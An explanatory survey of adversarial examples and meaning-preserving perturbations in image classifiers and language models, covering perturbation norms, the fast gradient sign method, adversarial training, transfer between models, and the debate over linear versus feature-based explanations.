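# Small input changes in vision and language models: adversarial examples, meaning-preserving changes, and what each can show

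## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to small input changes?

Neural networks often change their answer when the input changes in a way that should make no difference. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, or shifts the picture by a few pixels. A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the same question contains a typo. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013, when they showed that they could compute a tiny change to an image that made a good classifier mislabel it.

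Since then, some researchers have kept searching for the input change that most harms a particular model's performance. Others apply changes chosen without reference to the model, such as noise, fog, typos and rewordings, and count how often the model's answer changes. Both groups say they measure "robustness", which causes a fair amount of confusion. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) complained that many papers used the word as though it meant only resistance to deliberate attack.

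### Classifiers, losses and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a network might classify a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes. The network receives the photograph as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A loss function measures how bad the scores are. For this photograph, the loss is near zero when the network assigns almost all its confidence to "frog", and large when it assigns that confidence to "truck". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss.

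Training software computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The same calculation works for the input. If x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J(θ, x, y) the loss, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding value increases, so anyone who has the gradient knows which way to change every value to make the network do worse. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this gradient in a fast attack. Changing each value by 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, gave to a photograph.

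Calling a change "small" requires a measure of distance. The max norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank changes differently. Changing all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, gives a max norm of about 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.22. Changing only one value by 0.1 gives 0.1 for both norms, which is about 25 times the first change's max norm but less than half its Euclidean norm. Researchers usually pick a norm, set a limit on it called the perturbation budget, or epsilon (ε), and allow any change within that limit.

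Small changes are harder to define for sentences than for images. Suppose a model has to label "The film was dull" as a positive or negative review. A language model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each one. No word lies 0.004 away from "dull", so although the gradient with respect to an embedding still exists, it can only hint at which replacements might raise the loss. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, use a common method. At a chosen position, they list the 50 tokens that the gradient predicts would raise the loss most, try each of them in the sentence, and keep the one that actually raises it most. The distance between two sentences can be measured by counting the characters or words that differ, but this is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "The film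 was not dull" adds only one word to the original sentence but reverses its meaning.

### How someone chose the change

A search against the model uses its gradient, its scores, or just its answers to find changes that worsen its performance. An adversarial example is an input produced by such a search or otherwise built to make the model err. A blind rule changes inputs without using the responses of the model under test.

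Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", conceded that it had no standard definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) preferred to define it by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake. Under that definition, the change need not be small and the attack need not succeed. If success were required, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, likewise defines an adversarial example as an input supplied by an adversary, whatever its other properties. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) instead applies the term to any error close to a clean image, however anyone finds it. Defining the term by the input's origin is more useful for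 comparing the two research traditions, because they differ in how they choose changes.

To compare searched changes with random ones, Chan and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to replace tokens in Wikipedia passages, then put random tokens in the same positions instead. The searched replacements disrupted the output more in all six models they tested. Those were small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. But because the positions were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of searching. It shows that a small effect from random changes doesn't guarantee a small effect from the worst change of the same kind.

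Blind testing usually means drawing many variants. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) drew 200 random variants of each prompt by changing its layout or adding things like keyboard typos and invisible characters.

A tester can also draw k variants at random, run the model on all of them, and report only the one on which it did worst. The reported variant then depends on the model, even though the draws didn't. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, call this "worst-of-k" and place it between a random choice and an exhaustive search. They rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. A standard network scored 92.6% on the untouched images and 60.9% after one random rotation and shift. Its score fell to 20.1% when they kept the worst of ten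 random draws, and to 2.8% when they kept the worst of all 775 combinations on a grid.

They also ran a 200-step gradient search over the same rotations and shifts. It left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than after a single random rotation and shift. The loss rises and falls so unevenly as an image rotates that the search gets stuck on low peaks. A weak search can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

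*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared language models' best and worst results across sets of equivalent requests. Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst results differed by 45 percentage points, and its worst was 9.4%.

### What the change leaves intact

A change to an input may keep the pixels close to the original, keep the correct label, or keep the meaning, and it can do one of these without doing another. Knowing how someone chose the change is not enough to tell what it preserves.

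Much of the appeal of pixel closeness is that it is the easiest to check. If the budget is tiny, the two images look alike and the correct label can hardly have changed. But images that look alike can be far apart in pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Resistance to one kind of change also doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand changes within a max-norm budget, and it scored 6.0% against the grid of rotations and shifts, hardly better than the ordinary network's 2.8%.

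Adding fog to a photograph is neither an adversarial change nor a small one. Hendrycks and Dietterich overlay computer-generated fog at five levels of severity, using a new random pattern for each picture and no information about any classifier. The fog changes the pixel values a lot, but a person can usually still recognize the object. Tests of this kind assume that the correct label stays the same, which Ford and colleagues state explicitly for their own noisy images. That assumption is less secure when the fog is heavy.

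For text, the natural requirement is that a change preserve meaning, so that the correct answer and the content relevant to it both stay the same. This is stricter than keeping the label. Changing "The film was dull" to "The film was badly acted" keeps the review negative but gives a different reason. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 rule-based or model-written edits, most of them meant to preserve meaning, from doubled spaces and typos to full paraphrases. People can disagree about whether a given edit does preserve meaning.

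A change that preserves meaning can still be an attack. *SPARTA* (2025) describes a search for paraphrases that defeat models which outline an object in a picture from a written request. The search keeps the request grammatical and its meaning the same, and looks for wordings that make the outline worse. By the loosest of its criteria, a 10% relative drop in the overlap between the model's outline and the true one, it succeeded up to 68% of the time. So every combination occurs:

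| What stays intact | Chosen by a search against the model | Chosen by a blind rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, nearly | A gradient-guided push of 0.007 per value | Faint random noise |
| The correct label, with pixels far apart | The most harmful rotation on a grid | Fog |
| The meaning of a text | A searched-for paraphrase | A doubled space or a typo |

### Error sets and the numbers people report

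A model's error set is all the inputs it answers wrongly. Each possible 32 by 32 color image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the error set is a region of that space. Ford and colleagues treat attack research and noise research as two ways of measuring this region. Researchers who study attacks check whether any point within distance ε of the clean frog image lies in the error set, while those who study noise measure what share of randomly altered frog images falls inside it.

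Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly under every allowed change. In practice, it is measured only over the changes that somebody tried, so the true figure is the same or lower. Average accuracy under change is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the model, x is the input, y is the correct answer, and c is a change drawn at random from a stated distribution. Consistency is the probability that f(c(x)) = f(x), meaning that the change leaves the model's answer the same. It doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so a model that labels every input "truck" is perfectly consistent.

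Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a model is tested on 20 rewordings of each of 10 questions, or 200 prompts in total. It gets exactly one rewording wrong for each of five questions and the rest right. It has answered 195 of 200 prompts correctly, so its average accuracy is 97.5%. But it answered every rewording correctly for only five of the ten questions, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. If all five failures had been on one question, average accuracy would still be 97.5%, but worst-case accuracy would be 90%.

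Worst-of-k accuracy falls from the average toward the worst case as k grows, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing k. If a question has one bad rewording among its 20, a tester who draws 5 has a one-in-four chance of including it. The expected score across all questions is then 87.5%, compared with 75% for 10 draws.

A model's measured consistency depends on how agreement is counted. Across 20 rewordings of each question, 95% of pairs of answers agree (assuming each question has one right answer), but all 20 answers match for only 50% of questions.

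Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) scores each input by the probability that random noise leaves it in the same class, and notes that adversarial robustness records only whether this probability is below one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an item as a failure only when the share of harmful changes exceeds a set tolerance. In the example above, all ten questions pass at a tolerance of 5%, and five pass at 1%.

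Real models can keep nearly the same overall accuracy while many of their individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but on many questions a model switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. When Tran swapped in easily confused words, around fifty of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy barely moved because the edit corrected some answers and made others wrong.

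### Explanations, and why input changes test them

In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. A feature attribution scores how much each pixel or word contributed to that output. For "The film was dull", it might give "dull" a score of 0.9 and the other words scores close to zero. Language models can also write explanations in sentences. Either kind can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (reflecting what actually produced the output). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation.

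Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they test explanations by changing the input. If "dull" drove the negative label, deleting it should lower the model's confidence in that label, and keeping only that word should roughly preserve the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a related test for written explanations, in which researchers insert a word that changes the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Another test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "film" with "movie", and checks that the attribution stays the same when the answer does. As Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, this last test needs the extra assumption that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is also similar.

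Deleting a word can also make the input unnatural. If "dull" is removed from "The film was dull", the model's confidence may fall because "The film was" is an odd review, regardless of how much "dull" contributed to the original prediction. Sun therefore treats such tests as specific diagnostics to use alongside other evidence about an explanation.

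## How did Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples?

Researchers were fooling machine-learning systems before deep networks became dominant in image recognition. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a linear classifier while leaving it readable. In 2013, researchers showed for the first time that changes too small to see could fool some of the best image classifiers of the time.

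### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search as a minimization problem. Take an image x and pick a wrong label l. The task is to find the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the classifier gives x + r the label l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized

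c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The first term penalizes large changes, and the second penalizes images that the network doesn't label l. The number c sets the balance between the two, and they adjusted it to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. To do the minimizing they used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows the gradient while estimating how the gradient itself changes from step to step.

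The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. With AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, they took an assortment of photographs that it labeled correctly and got it to call them all ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value. (This is a root mean square: square each pixel's change, take the average, then take the square root.)

They also compared searched changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 gray pixels. With searched changes of about 0.06 per pixel, a linear classifier and a small neural network got every digit wrong. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about 16 times as large and makes the digits hardly readable, but accuracy with that noise was still 51%. It is surprising that such small searched changes were enough, given how much random noise the classifier could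 handle. The 0% accuracy means little by itself, because the search is designed to keep going until it succeeds.

Changes tuned to fool one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. Changes tuned to fool A on every test image also fooled B on 26.2% of them and C on 5.9%. Both networks got about 2% wrong on unchanged images. When the researchers scaled the changes up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% for B and 43% for C. Random noise of that size left both error rates below 3%.

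The noise comparison matters because a big enough change will worsen any model's performance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that common transfer tests, which often allow changes of 16/255 per pixel value, may mostly measure damage to the image. The simplest version of that objection doesn't apply to Szegedy and colleagues' result, since equally large random noise had almost no effect.

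"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" scattered throughout the space of images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational. Likewise, a test set might never contain an adversarial example even though every test image has one nearby. This explanation leaves open why training would produce such a strange function, and why two networks trained on different images would have their pockets in the same places.

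### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argued a year later that nothing so exotic was needed. Two of them, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had worked on the 2013 paper. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and x the list of inputs, the score is the dot product w·x. Adding a change η to the input gives

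w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the score moves by w·η, whatever the original image was.

Suppose no single input may change by more than ε. The score rises most if we add ε to each input with a positive weight and subtract ε from each input with a negative weight, so the best change is η = ε·sign(w). With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, this change is (+ε, −ε, +ε), and it raises the score by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. In general, with n inputs and weights whose average absolute value is m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the size of the change, measured by the max norm, stays at ε.

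A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the signs are random instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The score then typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 0.027. Every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the effect is smaller with random signs by a factor of √n, about 388 here.

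If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of −5 means a probability of 0.7%. The aligned change raises the score to about 5.5 and the probability to 99.6%. The random change leaves the probability at 0.7%.

The same arithmetic roughly accounts for the noisy digits. In a linear model, a perfectly aligned change typically moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same root-mean-square size. A digit has 784 pixels, so this factor is √784 = 28. An aligned change of 0.06 should therefore move the score about 1.7 times as far as noise with a standard deviation of 1 (0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7). The noise is also as likely to help the right answer as to hurt it.

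In Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, the model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the image contains other signals that look much stronger to a human eye. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers make them behave in fairly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. A ReLU, for instance, is a common type of unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the loss is close to linear around an image, then

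J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

and the gradient plays the part that the weights played before. The most harmful change within the budget is therefore

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and uses only the sign of each entry. It moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model that separates two classes, this is exactly the change that raises the loss most when no input value can move by more than ε. For a deep network it is an approximation, but it takes one gradient calculation where L-BFGS needs many.

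The approximation was good enough to make models misclassify many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class, and maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate after the attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
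| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel basically records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed pixel values, which had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, rather than to the usual scale from 0 to 1.

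Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. They also tracked the scores of all ten digit classes while moving one image further and further along the attack direction. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. If they lie all along a line, the direction of the change matters more than reaching a particular point.

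### Training on adversarial examples

A fast attack also made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its attacked version:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The software computes new adversarial examples throughout training, so they always target the current network. On MNIST, training this way cut the maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

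The network also did slightly better on ordinary digits. A larger version misclassified 1.14% of them without adversarial training and an average of 0.78% over five runs with it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two control networks to test whether random noise would work as well as adversarial training. Both used the same maximum change per pixel, ε. For one network, they randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and for the other, they drew each pixel's change uniformly from −ε to ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, respectively, so training on noise had hardly helped. The linear account predicts this because random changes mostly cancel in the dot product, so training on them rarely gives the network a difficult input.

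The 17.9% figure is for a single-step attack, and later researchers built stronger attacks that take many steps. The experiment is still a fair comparison between training methods, because the limit on the size of the changes and the attack used at test time were the same for each. The results differed greatly depending on whether the training changes were aligned with the gradient.

### Why one example fools several models

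Goodfellow and colleagues thought linearity could explain transfer too. In a linear model, any change that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, so an attack doesn't have to match a model's weights exactly. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, their gradients will point in similar directions, and a change that raises one network's loss will often raise the others' too. That would also explain why different models tend to give the same wrong answer.

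They tested this by building adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and showing them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF (radial basis function) network. Each unit in an RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near a particular point. On examples that both the softmax classifier and the maxout network got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The same comparison between the RBF network and the maxout network gave 54.3%.

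With nine wrong digits to choose from, random mistakes would agree only about 11% of the time. The hypothesis predicts the higher agreement with the linear model, but the RBF network's 54.3% is harder for it to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often (53.6%), and inferred that it too had a strong linear component. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so almost any model is likely to mistake an altered 4 for a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded only that linearity was a major cause of transfer, and that it did not explain every shared mistake.

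Transfer also limits how much combining models helps against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training, then averaged their predictions. An attack designed against the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, and one designed against a single member still produced 87.9%.

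More recent results suggest that transfer depends on what the models have learned as well as on their architecture. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than from a ResNet to other architectures. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found weak transfer between two networks with the same architecture when only one of them had robust training, and stronger transfer between robust networks even when their architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better, both within and across architectures. These results fit the idea that similar functions have similar weak spots, which doesn't require the functions to be linear.

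### The "Potemkin village"

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from adversarial examples that classifiers that do very well on test sets are not learning the true concepts that determine the right label. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a row of false house fronts put up to impress a passing visitor, because it works well on naturally occurring images but fails on inputs unlike them.

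As a second kind of evidence for this, they tested models on 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise instead of slightly changed images, and counted it as an error if a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The RBF network never made it. So the maxout network had learned to tell digits from one another but not from things that aren't digits.

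The RBF network also had suitably low confidence when it misclassified adversarial examples. It got 55.4% of the MNIST adversarial examples wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This probably doesn't mean that it is better at recognizing digits in general. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that RBF units generalize poorly, because they respond only to inputs close to a stored point. A model can therefore have low confidence on unusual inputs and still perform worse on ordinary ones.

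I think the inference that these networks hadn't learned the concept of a frog is right in a narrow sense but too strong in a broad one. It is right if learning the concept means giving the correct answer on every image that people can't tell apart from a frog photograph. But a network that correctly labels thousands of photographs that weren't in its training data must have picked up on something that correlates with frogs, so it is more than a false front. An adversarial example shows that this something can change while the image still looks like a frog to people, but it doesn't identify what the network picked up on.

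### How the linear account has held up

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account most directly, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a single linear function within each one. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. On the strictest reading of the linear account, the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart should stay within one region.

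Sotoudeh and Thakur found many borders between linear regions along the attack direction. Over the same distance, the attack direction crossed more borders than a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. So networks are, if anything, unusually nonlinear along the directions that fool them.

Crossing borders between linear regions might not matter if the gradients on either side were nearly the same. Goodfellow and colleagues had described the scores as piecewise linear, which allows for some bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way to the attacked image, and the average error was above 250%. This is strong evidence that the gradient at the starting point describes the network poorly even a short distance away. It weakens the linear explanation a little less than it seems to, because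 the change in loss along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along that line. The rest of the gradient can change a great deal without affecting the attack.

The results for robustly trained networks also fit poorly with the linearity explanation. If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, more robust networks should be less linear. On CIFAR-10, by this measure, they were more linear. An ordinary network crossed about 1.5 times as many linear regions in the attack direction as one trained on multi-step attacks, and about 3.4 times as many as one trained with DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds. The MNIST results were mixed. The ordinary network crossed about three times as many regions as the DiffAI network, but slightly fewer than the one trained on multi-step attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust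 or being robust gives it fewer regions.

Some evidence supports the linear explanation. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) cites plots of the area around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images in which the boundary between labels looks approximately straight. But each plot shows only two directions, and a boundary can look straight even when the scores on either side of it don't change linearly. Such plots also can't settle a problem that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli raise in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Attacks that take many small steps work better than attacks that take one, but if the loss were linear within the allowed range of changes, a single step would already be the best possible.

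Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected to the argument about dimensions. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), they pointed out that w·η grows with the number of inputs, but so does w·x, the score of the clean image, so their ratio stays constant as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked as large as before.

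They also built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. In their made-up images, the left half was random noise and the right half was all black or all white. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave the pixels on the right roughly equal weights. The only way to change its answer was to turn the right half gray, which anyone would notice. So a linear model with many inputs isn't necessarily vulnerable.

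However, enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, and results on real photographs look different. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several sizes and trained separate networks at each size. When image size increased from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. These figures compare the most robust network at each size. More inputs made the attack easier, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

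The growth is probably slower than ε·m·n would be with m fixed, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the absolute values in the gradient grows with √n. Multiplying that sum by ε gives the expected increase in loss from the fast gradient sign method. With weights of size 1/√n, the aligned change in the photograph example would move the score by about 2.7 instead of 10.5. The random change would shrink by the same factor, so the aligned one would still be 388 times as effective.

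That comparison between aligned and random changes has held up better than the rest of the linear account. It requires only that a network's gradient give a useful direction, and the fast gradient sign method showed that it does. The larger claim, that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, has not held up as a full explanation. It doesn't explain why training gives a network a gradient spread across thousands of pixels that people ignore, even though the classifier for black and white half-images learned to give no weight to the pixels that didn't matter.

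## What else could make adversarial examples exist?

Some researchers have argued that the faint patterns that networks respond to and people ignore do predict the correct label. Others think adversarial examples lie outside what the training data covered, so the network never learned how to classify them. A 2026 explanation starts from the enormous variety of images that a network confidently assigns to a single class.

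### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f(x) is positive on average for the +1 class and negative on average for the −1 class. It is robust if the average of y·f(x) stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

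Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using non-robust features. For example, an image might consist of just two values, which average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other. If the first value has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05, the second predicts the class better. If the variation is also normal and independent, the most accurate classifier adds the first value to 40 times the second and checks the sign of the sum. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses only the first value. But an attacker who can move each value by 0.2 reduces the accuracy of the classifier that uses both values to 7.6%, and that of the classifier that uses only the first to 78.8%.

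To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. For example, they took a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat and searched for a small change that made a trained network classify it as a deer. People would still call it a cat, but the researchers labeled it "deer". They changed and relabeled the whole training set this way, picking a target class for each photograph. Then they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

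| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (simplified version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing about real deer from them.

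The lowest accuracies in the table are the most impressive because they come from training with fixed targets. Every cat picture in that training set is labeled as a deer, so the visible content is misleading. A network that relied on it would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero.

These features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task could pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set.

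### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

A weakness of the random-target result is that a search pushing a cat picture toward "deer" may add a faint robust feature, such as a deer-like color, and the new network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs when trained on the random-target set, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. When trained on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine the fixed-target result.

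Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds adversarial examples with nothing useful in them. The search looks for a change that makes one network choose the target class while ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, keep giving the right answer. In symbols, it minimizes

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss, f the attacked network and fᵢ the other ten. Nakkiran compared this with a standard multi-step gradient attack, allowing both to change each value by up to 8/255, and then repeated the fixed-target experiment with each.

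| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's agreement with the shifted labels (cat as deer) | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to label cats as deer. So the attacked network had weaknesses that didn't correspond to anything in real photographs, and a search could almost always find them.

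Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, which suggests that memorizing the wrong labels caused the fragility.

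In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs therefore won't be enough. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which is what they would expect if shared features cause transfer. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one. They answered that copying helps on real photographs only if the copied features are useful there, which seems right.

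In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. They used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to build training images that kept mainly non-robust or mainly robust features, then trained new networks on these images in four ways. One way used labels throughout. The other three used tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and needed labels only for a simple linear classifier at the end. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy of networks trained the same way on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while those trained on non-robust features kept only 31%.

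Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That narrows the original claim considerably but doesn't refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as predicting labels. A more damaging finding concerns the other main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on "robust" images seemed to produce a robust network. Li and colleagues found only limited robustness under stronger attacks. Removing fragile features from the data may therefore achieve much less than it first appeared to.

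The basic experiment also works outside everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five medical tasks, using changes of at most 4/255 per value. A network trained only on altered, relabeled tissue slides scored 59.24% on ordinary slides, where guessing would give 11%. The score for pneumonia was 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. But Mouton, Rabe and colleagues chose the targets at random, so Goh's objection applies here too, at least to tasks with many classes.

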